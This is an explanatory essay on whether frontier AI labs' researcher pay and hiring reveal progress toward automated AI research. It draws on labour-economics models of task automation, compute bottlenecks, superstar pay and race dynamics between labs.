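# AI researcher hiring and pay as a signal of automated AI research

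## What researcher pay and hiring might reveal about AI progress

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Human employees still direct the research behind each new model, but the labs aim to hand more and more of that research to the models themselves, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). If the labs succeed, the number or kind of researchers they need will change.

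Labs keep most of their research secret, but outsiders can see some of their hiring and pay. Labs advertise jobs, their employees post their careers online, reporters hear about large pay offers, and publicly traded companies have to publish accounts. Pay and hiring might therefore indicate how far AI has taken over AI research, but it is hard to know which changes to expect. Researchers could become very expensive as AI improves, because each of them gets more done. Labs could instead stop recruiting because AI does what the recruits would have done, or pay could rise first and recruiting stop later.

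### What researchers do in a week

Labs employ research scientists and research engineers. A research scientist usually has a doctorate and a list of publications, and works on new methods. A research engineer usually has a software background, and writes and runs the code that turns a method into a trained model. The two jobs overlap. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) gives examples of scientists who mostly write software and engineers who are first authors on papers, and Anthropic gives all its technical staff the same title. Counting only people with "scientist" on their profile would miss much of the research workforce. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including those who build its infrastructure. That broad sense suits the question here because AI could take over either job.

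Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others. Suppose a researcher suspects that a version that needs less computation would work as well as the usual one. Having the idea may take an afternoon. The researcher then has to write and debug the code, train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and persuade colleagues that the difference is real and worth a bigger test. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), one researcher described spending at least a month on variants of attention like this. Others said that planning matters a great deal but goes quickly, while coding and debugging take up most of the day, even for senior people.

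Engineers spend more of their week on computing systems. The sample projects in Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training* include preparing very large datasets and spreading one training job over thousands of chips. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, is for the team that keeps the company's main training runs going. Its members trace hardware and network faults, build monitoring dashboards, run experiments to make training faster, and answer call-outs on evenings and weekends when a launch is near.

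*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, sorts this work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It is named after O\*NET, the US database of the tasks in about a thousand occupations. The list is useful because AI has advanced more on some tasks than on others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers now run coding agents (AI systems that write and execute code independently) throughout the day, often several at once. In January 2026 these agents mostly wrote code, the same work that Owen's researchers spent their days on. By August the agents were doing more of everything, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output, and people still set the priorities.

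### What a frontier lab buys

A lab pays for people's time and for time on computer chips. Research compute is the computing power it uses for experiments, most of which lead to nothing a customer sees. The lab also uses chips for the final training run, which produces the model it releases, and for serving, or inference, which means running that model for customers.

Final training runs take up only a minority of the development budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final runs of released models. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

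Compute affects researcher pay in two ways. Researchers cannot test ideas without chips, so a researcher's value to a lab depends on how much research compute the lab has. Labs also pay for researchers and chips from the same budget. A lab that expects more progress from another thousand chips than from another ten researchers will buy the chips, however good the researchers are.

### The terms

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers. It ranges from a model that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Partial automation is familiar from the washing machine, which took over the scrubbing and left people the sorting and folding. Folding then became a bottleneck task, one that the machine cannot do and that limits the whole process. Even with ten washing machines, a household can put away only as many shirts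 as someone has time to fold. OpenAI expects the same pattern in research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and hold back the rest.

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does a growing part of AI research. Some writers call it an "intelligence explosion". Better AI does better research, which makes better AI. A savings account whose interest rate rose with the balance would grow in the same way, slowly for years and then very fast. Epoch AI notes that a takeoff could start well before AI does all of the research. But progress could also stay slow even with AI doing nearly all the tasks, if research compute ran short or if humans still had to do one essential task.

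An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose a bakery has one oven and three bakers. If a fourth baker would let it sell another 20 loaves a day, those 20 loaves are the fourth baker's marginal product. A fifth might add only 5, because the oven is nearly full. The owner keeps hiring as long as the extra loaves bring in more than the extra wage costs. If several bakeries compete for the same bakers, the wage tends to settle near the value of what the last baker hired adds. Marginal product is different from how much bakers matter overall, since the bakery can't open without any bakers, yet a tenth may add nothing. Similarly, human researchers could stay indispensable to a lab that has little reason to hire more of them, because one more would add almost nothing.

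Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. Ovens and bakers are complements, because a second oven makes a fifth baker worth hiring. A machine that shapes loaves is a substitute for a baker who shapes them by hand. AI can complement some people in a lab while substituting for others. An agent that writes code quickly makes a person with good judgement about experiments more valuable, since that person can now try more of them, but it makes a person whose whole job was writing the code less valuable.

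Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily two inputs replace each other. It is roughly the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If butter becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to margarine, and cooks then use 30 per cent more margarine for each pound of butter, the elasticity is 3. For left and right shoes it is zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever each one costs.

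When AI gets cheaper relative to researchers, its share of a lab's spending on the two grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose the price of AI work falls by half relative to researchers' pay. With an elasticity of 2, a lab would use four times as much AI per researcher, and its spending on AI would double relative to its spending on researchers. With an elasticity of one half, it would use only about 1.4 times as much AI per researcher, and researchers' share of the budget would grow. Researchers don't necessarily lose out even when the elasticity is high, because cheaper AI makes research as a whole better value, and a lab may respond by doing much more of it, with more people as well as more AI.

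### Three patterns

If a takeoff is beginning, researchers' pay might rise. As AI does part of the work, each researcher can run more experiments, and the tasks that still need a person limit overall progress more. Few people do those tasks well, and training more takes years, so labs have to outbid one another to hire them.

Labs might also freeze hiring. If AI can do the work the next recruit would have done, a lab can spend that salary on chips instead. It would probably stop recruiting well before it dismissed anyone, because existing staff know how its systems work and could take that knowledge to a rival.

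The last possibility is that pay rises first and hiring freezes later. As long as some necessary tasks need people, better AI makes the people who do them more valuable. Once AI can do those tasks too, employers gain nothing by hiring another researcher.

A rise in researchers' pay in a given year does not show whether pay will keep rising or later freeze. Chan and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about headcount. They expect a drop in headcount to suggest automation, but they also expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could stay high or even grow until late in the process. Employment contracts and recruiting rounds also run for months or years, so a very fast takeoff might be largely over before pay or hiring adjusted.

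### Why pay and headcount belong together

Pay is a price and headcount is a quantity, and a change in either is ambiguous on its own. If strawberries become more expensive, demand may have risen or frost may have killed half the crop. The number sold usually shows which happened, because sales rise when demand grows and fall when frost cuts supply.

The same reasoning works for researchers, up to a point. If pay and headcount rise together, labs want more researchers than before, and if both fall, they want fewer. Rising pay with a flat headcount is harder to interpret. Labs may be trying to expand and failing to find people, or they may have decided that they need only their current researchers and must pay more to keep them. These explanations are nearly opposite as evidence about automation, and distinguishing them requires more information, such as how many vacancies the labs have. Labs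 may also freeze hiring for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a shortage of funds or a change of strategy, though rising pay makes a shortage of funds unlikely.

Headcount is also an imperfect measure of hiring. A lab with 1,000 researchers that loses 100 a year and recruits 100 has a flat headcount even though it is hiring steadily. If it stops recruiting, its headcount falls by a tenth over the year without any dismissals, and an outsider who counts staff once a year will notice late. Pay can also change for reasons unrelated to the value of the work. Anthropic advertises its London research engineering post at a base salary of £250,000 to £435,000 plus equity, a stake in the company that rises and falls with its valuation. An employee's pay can therefore double in a good year for AI shares even if nobody has decided that their work is worth more.

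### Stars, averages and beginners

"Researcher pay" can mean star pay, average pay or median pay, and these can move differently. In the 2025 bidding war, labs made enormous offers to a few well-known people. A lab may have reasons for such an offer that have little to do with automation, such as keeping a star from working for a rival. Average pay is closer to what labs think a typical researcher adds, but a few stars can distort it. If a lab pays 1,000 people $500,000 each and then raises ten of them to $50 million, the average almost doubles to $995,000, even though the other 990 got no raise. The median stays at $500,000, which makes it the better measure where it is available.

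A hiring freeze can raise average pay. Suppose a lab has 600 senior researchers paid $800,000 each and 400 juniors paid $300,000 each, for an average of $600,000. It stops hiring juniors, and their number falls to 200 as people leave. The average rises 12.5 per cent to $675,000, although nobody's pay has changed. An observer who saw only the average would conclude that researchers were in greater demand.

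Entry-level hiring therefore needs to be tracked separately, and automation would plausibly show up there first. Labs give beginners well-defined tasks and check the results, which is also how researchers now use agents. OpenAI calls its 2026 milestone an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

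Labs also hire junior researchers for the work they will do once they are senior. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a graduate who joins in December 2026 would have fifteen months before then to become useful enough to justify the training. A lab that expects to meet such a target might cut junior hiring now, regardless of what its agents can do today. The junior share of staff has fallen at Anthropic, but the fall could reflect what the lab expects to automate as much as what it has already automated.

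### Where the evidence comes from

This section begins with economic theory, which explains when AI would raise or lower researchers' pay and why a race between labs might make a few people so expensive. Models of takeoff apply similar reasoning to AI research, and past occupations show what happened to pay and employment when workers and employers expected automation. The direct evidence on the labs is less complete. It consists of reported deals and pay offers, company accounts that divide spending between compute and staff, and counts of employees by seniority, all limited to what outsiders can observe. Reports of AI-written code and measurements of research speed are also needed to check whether AI was doing the research when pay or hiring changed. Payroll and résumé studies cover far more people than the labs employ, though most of those people write ordinary software. The section ends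 with causes other than automation that could produce many of the same figures, such as plentiful investment or a general slump in technology hiring.

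## Economic theory: what happens to researchers' pay as AI takes over their tasks

Economists usually study automation by dividing a job into tasks and asking which of them a machine can do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the example of producing a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, and selling the result. The paper defines automation as moving a task from people to machines, so a tool that only makes people faster at a task they keep does not count.

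Research can also be divided into tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones list parts of their own work that machines have made easier or taken over, such as typing papers, fetching articles from libraries and solving mathematical problems. They model the production of ideas as a set of tasks, just as other economists model the production of goods. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks involved in research at AI labs.

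### Displacement and productivity

When AI takes over a task, the people who did it have less to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But research also becomes cheaper, so a lab may want more of it, and each extra project needs people for whatever AI cannot do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Demand for researchers grows if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect and shrinks if it is smaller.

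The total an employer pays its workers equals the value the business adds times the share of that value that goes to labour. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers labour's share, so workers' total pay rises only if the value added grows enough to make up for it. Suppose a lab's research is worth $1 billion a year and researchers receive 60 per cent of that, or $600 million. AI then takes over some of their tasks, and their share falls to 40 per cent. Their total pay rises to $800 million if the research is now worth $2 billion, but falls to $480 million if it is worth only $1.2 billion.

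A mediocre AI agent can reduce researchers' pay more than an excellent one. Workers are most likely to lose when the machine is only slightly better than the people it replaces and those people were paid little, because the employer then saves little and has little reason to expand. For example, a coding agent that barely beat a junior engineer on cost and quality would reduce demand for junior engineers without making anyone else much more valuable.

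Labour still has value after two centuries of automation because, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, technology has also created new tasks for people. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. AI researchers have new tasks too, such as supervising several coding agents at once, but these will support their pay only as long as AI cannot do them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks contain new elements. Writing prompts for a language model, for example, consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading the output and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models existed. An AI that had learned those elements could also do the next job that combined them.

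### Ten tasks

A small example shows how far pay could rise. Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks, from choosing the question to writing up the result. Each takes a researcher one hour, and the project is worthless if any task is missing. A researcher who works ten hours a day finishes one project a day. AI then learns the tasks one at a time and does them at negligible cost.

Once AI does five of the tasks, a project needs only five hours of human work, and the researcher finishes two a day. Once it does nine, the researcher finishes ten projects a day. If a is the share of tasks that AI does, output per researcher is 1/(1 − a) projects a day. Most of the gain comes late, since automating the ninth task adds five projects a day, compared with one for the first five tasks combined.

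If the number of researchers is fixed, labs compete for them, and each extra project is worth the same, then pay rises in line with output and is ten times higher once AI has taken over the ninth task. Automating the tenth task reverses this, because a project then needs no researcher, and a lab will employ one only if that costs no more than running an AI copy that does the same work. If the chips for a copy cost $40 an hour, no researcher can earn more than $40 an hour.

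Aghion and colleagues derive the rising part of this path. In their model, a fixed number of researchers works on a shrinking set of tasks, so the number of researchers per remaining task is S/(1 − β), where S is the number of researchers and β the automated share. Korinek and Suh have a more general formula. With unlimited machines, the wage equals its starting level times (1 − a) to the power 1/(σ − 1), where a is the automated share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Setting σ to zero gives the ten-task example, in which no amount of one task makes up for a lack of another. With σ at 0.5, the wage would be 4 times its starting level at 50 per cent automation and 100 times at 90 per cent. A little substitutability makes the rise steeper because a lab with unlimited free AI work can do far more of the automated tasks to partly make up for the scarce human work. For instance,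 it might run a thousand experiments instead of carefully choosing ten.

Real tasks take unequal amounts of time, so a is better understood as the share of researchers' hours that AI saves. Coding and debugging took up most of the day for the researchers Owen interviewed. If they take 60 per cent of it, an AI that does both raises output to 2.5 times its previous level, even if they make up only a few entries on Epoch AI's list. AI also saves hours when it does only part of a task. Epoch AI grades the automation of each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At grade 3, AI does large chunks and a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. An AI that halved the human time on all ten tasks would raise output as much as one that did five of them completely. Time spent checking AI's work reduces the gain. If AI does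 nine tasks but the researcher spends an hour per project checking them, output is five projects a day instead of ten.

### How essential the remaining tasks are

The example assumes that every task is essential. Economists call such tasks weak links, because the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. In the extreme case, Jones and Tonetti (2026) write in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, even if machines supplied an infinite amount of every task but one, output could be no larger than the amount of the remaining task. Anyone who can do more of that task is then worth a great deal. In research, Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones (2025) concluded in slides that weak links can keep wages high "at least for a while", and gave radiologists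 as an example.

AI research may not work like this. In Aghion and colleagues' model, if tasks substitute easily for one another, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, enough machines can produce any quantity of ideas without researchers. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which fits the weak-link view of ordinary production. That estimate may not hold for an AI lab, where the inputs are chips and researchers and the work changes every few months. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones to disagreement about how severe bottlenecks are.

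A lab might also eliminate the need for a bottleneck task instead of automating it. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise results for colleagues, which AI systems may not need if they can share information in other ways. People who earned a premium for their scarce skill at writing those memos would lose that premium even if no AI ever wrote one. Counting the tasks that humans do today can therefore overstate how many must be automated before researchers' pay falls.

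### How pay falls

In the ten-task example, pay holds up until AI takes over the last task, because AI work is free and unlimited. Korinek and Suh reach a different result by assuming a fixed amount of machine capacity. As automation advances, that capacity spreads over more tasks, while workers crowd into the fewer tasks that remain. Eventually each remaining human task has as many workers as each automated task has machines. Workers are then no longer scarcer than machines, and their pay falls to the return on a machine.

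When this happens depends on the ratio of machines to workers. If each worker has one machine that can do as much as a person, it happens at 50 per cent automation. With ten machines per worker it happens at 10/11, or 91 per cent, and with a hundred at 99 per cent. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb ever faster until about 80 per cent of tasks are automated. Once automation passes about 83 per cent, wages drop steeply, and by 91 per cent they have lost about 85 per cent of their value.

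Korinek and Suh also simulate economies that keep building machines. More machines make workers scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end. If it takes five, they collapse after about three. If the supply of ever harder tasks is endless and AI automates them slowly enough, wages rise forever. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year. These dates follow from assumed speeds of automation for a whole economy, so they are not forecasts for AI labs. The simulations do show that wages can fall well before AI does everything, and that the fall need not be permanent.

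Whether pay drops suddenly or levels off depends on what limits automation. *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy in which AI can eventually do all work. If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, labs automate the last human task as soon as AI can do it, and pay drops at once to the cost of the compute needed to replicate the worker. If compute is the limit, AI may be able to do the task long before it is worth using, because the chips would cost more than the researcher. Labs switch only when pay has reached the cost of the AI copy, so pay doesn't drop suddenly, and it follows that cost from then on.

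The ceiling on researchers' pay could be high. Chips that can do research are valuable, so an AI copy of a researcher that needed thousands of them could cost more than a researcher earns today. But researchers lose the premium for being the only ones who can do something essential.

### When experiments run short

Labs may also run short of research compute. In the ten-task example, a lab might have 100 researchers, who at first finish 100 projects a day, and enough chips to run 300 projects a day.

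| Share of tasks done by AI | Projects each researcher could finish per day | Projects the lab finishes | Projects one more researcher would add | Most researchers the lab can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 | 1 | 300 |
| 50% | 2 | 200 | 2 | 150 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 250 | 2.5 | 120 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 300 | 0 | 90 |
| 80% | 5 | 300 | 0 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 300 | 0 | 30 |

The chips are fully used once each researcher can finish three projects a day, which happens when a reaches two thirds, partway through the seventh task. An extra researcher adds more as a rises towards that point, but nothing after it, however productive each researcher becomes. When a is 90 per cent, 30 people can finish all 300 projects, so the lab needs only 30 per cent of its original staff.

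The last column falls from the start. Before any automation, this lab could use 200 more researchers than it has. At 50 per cent automation it could use only 50 more, although each would be worth twice as much. Vacancies might therefore give some warning of a hiring freeze while pay was still rising.

More chips delay the point at which extra researchers lose their value. If the lab can run c times its original number of projects, that point comes at a = 1 − 1/c, which is 67 per cent when c is 3 and 90 per cent when c is 10. If a lab's experiment capacity tripled from 3 to 9 times its original level, about as fast as OpenAI's compute budget grew in 2026, the threshold would rise from 67 to 89 per cent. AI would have to take over tasks very quickly to reach a threshold rising at that rate.

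Korinek and Suh find a similar effect when production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Wages then peak at a lower level of automation. In one simulation, where the fixed input receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25. Without the fixed input, wages in that scenario would rise forever. Factories can make more chips, so their supply is not fixed, but Korinek and Suh expect chips to be a bottleneck in the short term. How far labs can replace staff with chips is an empirical question.

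### Higher pay or more people

The ten-task example held the number of researchers fixed, so the extra demand could only raise pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that a change in the wage bill is divided between pay and employment, depending on how readily the supply of workers responds, but they do not model the split.

Suppose labs employ 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each, and AI doubles the total that labs are willing to spend on researchers to $1 billion. If nobody else can do the work, pay doubles to $1 million and headcount stays at 1,000. If enough equally able people would take the job at $500,000, headcount doubles to 2,000 and pay stays the same. If each 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 1 per cent more researchers, pay and headcount both rise by about 41 per cent, to $707,000 and roughly 1,400 people.

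Over a year or two, the supply of experienced AI researchers is probably close to fixed, since a doctorate takes years and few places offer experience of training very large models. Over a longer period, high pay will draw in physicists, mathematicians and software engineers. A single lab can grow quickly by recruiting from its rivals, but when all labs do this, they raise pay without increasing the total number of researchers.

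A fall in demand for researchers may be harder to see in their pay than a rise. If the supply of researchers is fixed, theory implies that their pay should drop when demand falls. But employers rarely cut salaries, so a lab would more likely keep them unchanged, stop hiring and perhaps make smaller equity grants. An outsider could then see a hiring freeze at high pay even though the value of an extra researcher had already collapsed.

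### Juniors and seniors

A shortage of chips makes the differences between researchers matter more. The lab with capacity for 300 projects has no use for another person to carry them out, but it would gain a lot from someone better at choosing projects. If half as many of its experiments were dead ends, it would learn more from the same chips.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) presents a theory of how automating part of a job affects pay and employment. Most jobs combine expert tasks, which need training, with inexpert tasks that many people could do. If a machine takes over the inexpert tasks, the job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment grows and pay falls.

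Autor and Thompson's main example is two kinds of US clerk whose routine work was taken over by computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. That explanation resembles the case of the lab that runs out of chips, and data on pay and headcount alone would not be enough to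 distinguish the two explanations.

Coding is the less expert part of the job for a lab scientist with rare judgement about experiments, but the expert part for an engineer whose rarest skill is writing fast, correct code. When AI takes over coding, Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that the scientist's pay will rise. It also predicts that less specialised people will be able to do the engineer's job, and that more of them will be employed at lower pay. None of the three patterns in this debate combines more hiring with lower pay, so an observer who expected only those three could mistake the extra hiring for a sign that automation had stalled.

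In the ten-task example, AI can also eliminate juniors' jobs and raise seniors' pay without speeding up research. Suppose juniors do seven of the tasks, such as coding and debugging, and only seniors can do the other three, such as choosing the question and judging the result. A lab with 70 juniors and 30 seniors finishes 100 projects a day. If AI takes over the seven junior tasks, the lab has no more work for juniors, but it still finishes 100 projects a day because seniors still spend three hours on each. If everyone earned the same before and labs compete for seniors, the money that paid 100 people can now go to 30, and senior pay can rise to 3.3 times its old level. To speed up research, AI would also have to save seniors' time. If it took over one of their three tasks, the lab would finish 150 projects a day.

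In this example, junior hiring stops as soon as AI does one of the seven junior tasks, because the lab then needs only 60 juniors to keep its seniors busy. Real labs would reduce junior hiring less by giving juniors some of the seniors' work, if the juniors could do it. A lab that hires no juniors also trains no future seniors, which keeps senior pay high for as long as the lab needs seniors for the work.

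AI may overtake senior researchers too, only later. Korinek and Suh consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. As AI improves, it overtakes one group after another. A shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone below is paid what a machine would cost for the same work. If human ability has an upper limit, AI eventually overtakes the top group too.

### Which assumptions lead to which pattern

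Pay keeps rising if people still do some essential tasks, few people can do them, and labs add AI capacity and research compute fast enough that people remain the scarce input. All three conditions are necessary. If many people could do the remaining tasks, labs would hire more staff instead of raising pay, and if compute stopped growing, extra researchers would soon lack the compute to run experiments.

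Labs stop hiring without raising pay if they are already short of compute when automation begins. If the lab in the example had started with chips for only 100 projects, automating the first task would have left ten of its 100 researchers idle. Labs can also stop hiring before pay rises if AI substitutes so easily for researchers that no bottleneck forms, or if AI is only slightly better than the people it replaces and barely lowers the cost of research.

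Pay rises first and hiring freezes later if researchers are scarce at the start but later stop being scarce. In the examples, the scarcity ended when labs reached a limit on experiments at 67 per cent automation, when they reached a limit on machines at around 83 per cent, or when AI learned the last task. The later the scarcity ended, the higher pay rose beforehand. It reached three times its starting level with chips for 300 projects, and ten times with chips for 1,000. If AI takes over junior tasks first, the rise and the freeze can happen in the same year, as labs bid for senior researchers while turning graduates away.

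## Economic theory: why a few researchers are paid so much in a race

According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), a few stars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who already make about a million dollars a year. Dividing research into tasks can explain why senior researchers as a group might become more expensive, but it can't explain these gaps because it treats senior researchers as interchangeable. Gaps this large can arise when one person's work reaches a very large market, and they grow when labs race for a prize that goes mostly to the winner.

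### The superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why leading performers earn far more than those just below them, even though most of the audience can barely tell the two groups apart. Economists call his answer the superstar effect, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* describes it in plain language. The effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that a larger quantity of lesser work is a poor substitute for it.

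Recorded music meets both conditions. Streaming a song to ten million people costs almost nothing more than streaming it to ten thousand, and three mediocre songs do not replace a great one. If two songs cost the same and every listener finds one 2 per cent better, the better song gets all the plays. A plumber who is 2 per cent better can still fix only one sink at a time, so earns perhaps 2 per cent more. US pay data fit this account. Epoch AI calculates that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

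AI labs plausibly meet both conditions too. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and the same few models serve all of them, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user at once. An idea that raises revenue by half a per cent takes the same ability to come up with at a small company as at a large one, but it is worth $100,000 a year to a company with $20 million in annual sales and $100 million a year to one with $20 billion.

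Labs also cannot easily replace a star with several lesser researchers, because research compute limits how many experiments they can run. Epoch AI imagines a lab with room for ten large experiments at a time. A star chooses them well enough to get insights from three, while a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring a second very good researcher hardly helps, because the pair would get the same two insights. If an insight is worth $50 million to the lab, the lab should be willing to pay up to $50 million more for the star, even though the star is only 50 per cent better at choosing experiments.

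### Why extra researchers lose value

That example assumes that equally good researchers have identical ideas. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026) of the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses a less extreme assumption. It compares undiscovered improvements to apples on a tree. Each searcher finds a fixed fraction of the apples still within reach, so the next searcher always finds fewer.

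Suppose any very good researcher can reach the same 100 improvements, and each researcher in turn finds a tenth of whatever is left. The first finds 10, the twentieth finds 1.4 and the fifty-first finds 0.05. Now suppose a star, who can also reach ten improvements that nobody else can, joins after the first fifty. The star finds a tenth of those ten plus a tenth of what remains of the original 100, or about 1.05 improvements. That is 20 times what another very good researcher would add, although the star can reach only 10 per cent more improvements. The advantage depends on being rare, because if the lab already had thirty such stars, the next one would also find less than 0.05.

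Cunningham and Shetty built the model to study AI agents, which search cheaply but reach only the lower part of the tree. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is λe^(−H−A) + (1 − λ)e^(−H), where H and A are the amounts of searching done by humans and agents. The second term contains no A because agents cannot reach the upper branches. If agents are cheap enough, a lab should spend only on them until the low branches are so bare that spending the next dollar on a person would yield more apples than spending it on agents.

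In the example, if agents could find all 100 ordinary improvements, very good researchers would eventually have nothing left to find, but the star would still find one. If agents could also find the last ten, the star would no longer have an advantage.

The model probably understates the value of extra people because they can agree to search different branches instead of searching at random. It also leaves out limits on research compute.

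### What a hire is worth in a race

A race gives labs another reason to pay for small advantages. Suppose several labs are competing for a prize that only one of them can win, such as dominance of the market for automated labour. The most a lab should pay for a hire is then the prize multiplied by the increase in the lab's chance of winning it, plus anything the hire adds to ordinary revenue. With a prize of $1 trillion, raising that chance by 0.01 percentage points, say from 30 per cent to 30.01, is worth $100 million. Epoch AI, which thinks the prize could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, gives similar reasoning for the $100 million packages that Meta reportedly offered.

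A lab also gains by keeping the researcher away from its rivals. If two equal labs are racing and the researcher will join one or the other, the lab that hires them raises its chance of winning by 0.01 points and lowers its rival's by the same amount. The difference between getting the researcher and losing them is therefore 0.02 points, or $200 million. With three labs, the two that miss out share the loss, so the difference shrinks to 0.015 points, or $150 million. With eleven labs, it is $110 million.

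In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) model an extreme case of this motive, which they call talent hoarding. A company may buy a start-up for its staff even though they would produce more if they stayed where they were, because a rival that could use them better might otherwise get them. The company cannot license people to the rival, as it could a technology it was unable to use well. Talent hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors and one company finds the team before the others do. It is less likely when everyone bids at once, so it probably matters more for little-known teams than for famous researchers. A lab that hoards talent may pay a great deal for people who then do little research.

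The race premium is the most a lab should pay, but actual pay depends on the other bidders. If one lab values a researcher at $200 million and nobody else would offer more than $5 million, an offer slightly above $5 million may be enough. If two well-funded rivals want the same person, they can bid pay up most of the way to that maximum.

### When the premium peaks

How much a hire improves a lab's chance of winning depends on how much time the person saves and on how much a head start matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race as a contest in which arriving earlier improves a lab's odds without guaranteeing victory. If p is a lab's current chance of winning, the paper's formula implies that one more month of lead adds κp(1 − p) to that chance, where κ measures how much timing matters. The gain is largest when p is one half and approaches zero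 when the lab is almost certain to win or lose.

This example uses Gan's value for κ, 0.075 per month, and assumes a prize of $1 trillion and a lab with two rivals that are level with each other. A hire who saves the lab one day would be worth the following amounts.

| Lab's position | Chance of winning | Gain from one more month of lead | Value of a hire who saves one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months behind | 8% | 0.5 points | $180 million |
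| 12 months behind | 17% | 1.1 points | $350 million |
| Level | 33% | 1.7 points | $560 million |
| 12 months ahead | 55% | 1.9 points | $620 million |
| 24 months ahead | 75% | 1.4 points | $470 million |
| 48 months ahead | 95% | 0.4 points | $120 million |

When all three labs are level, a hire who saves about four hours over the whole race is worth $100 million. The dollar figures are illustrative because Gan chose κ to make the labs in his model race at an assumed speed, but the peak at a one-half chance does not depend on κ.

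Older theories of patent races also predict the most effort when competitors are close. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap narrows. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower competes vigorously while it has a chance of pulling ahead, but should drop out if the leader can be sure to stay in front. The leader may then have little reason to hurry. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that competition affects behavior only in the first stage, if at all. If hiring works the same way, the race premium could disappear long before anyone wins.

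*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a similar result about safety. In its model, teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level, on a scale from 0 to 1, is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. Once its lead is at least as large as e, the leader takes every precaution. The model does not include pay, but paying more for researchers is another way to move faster, so a comfortable lead should reduce the pressure to do that too. Enmity should raise pay, because a lab that regards a rival's victory as a disaster has more at stake than its own profits.

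Experiments give these theories mixed support. In Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), pairs of participants competed in simulated patent races. They invested most when level, less when ahead and least when behind. But Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment testing the model in Harris and Vickers' 1987 paper of the same name, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were reasonably close, and that the gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment as predicted.

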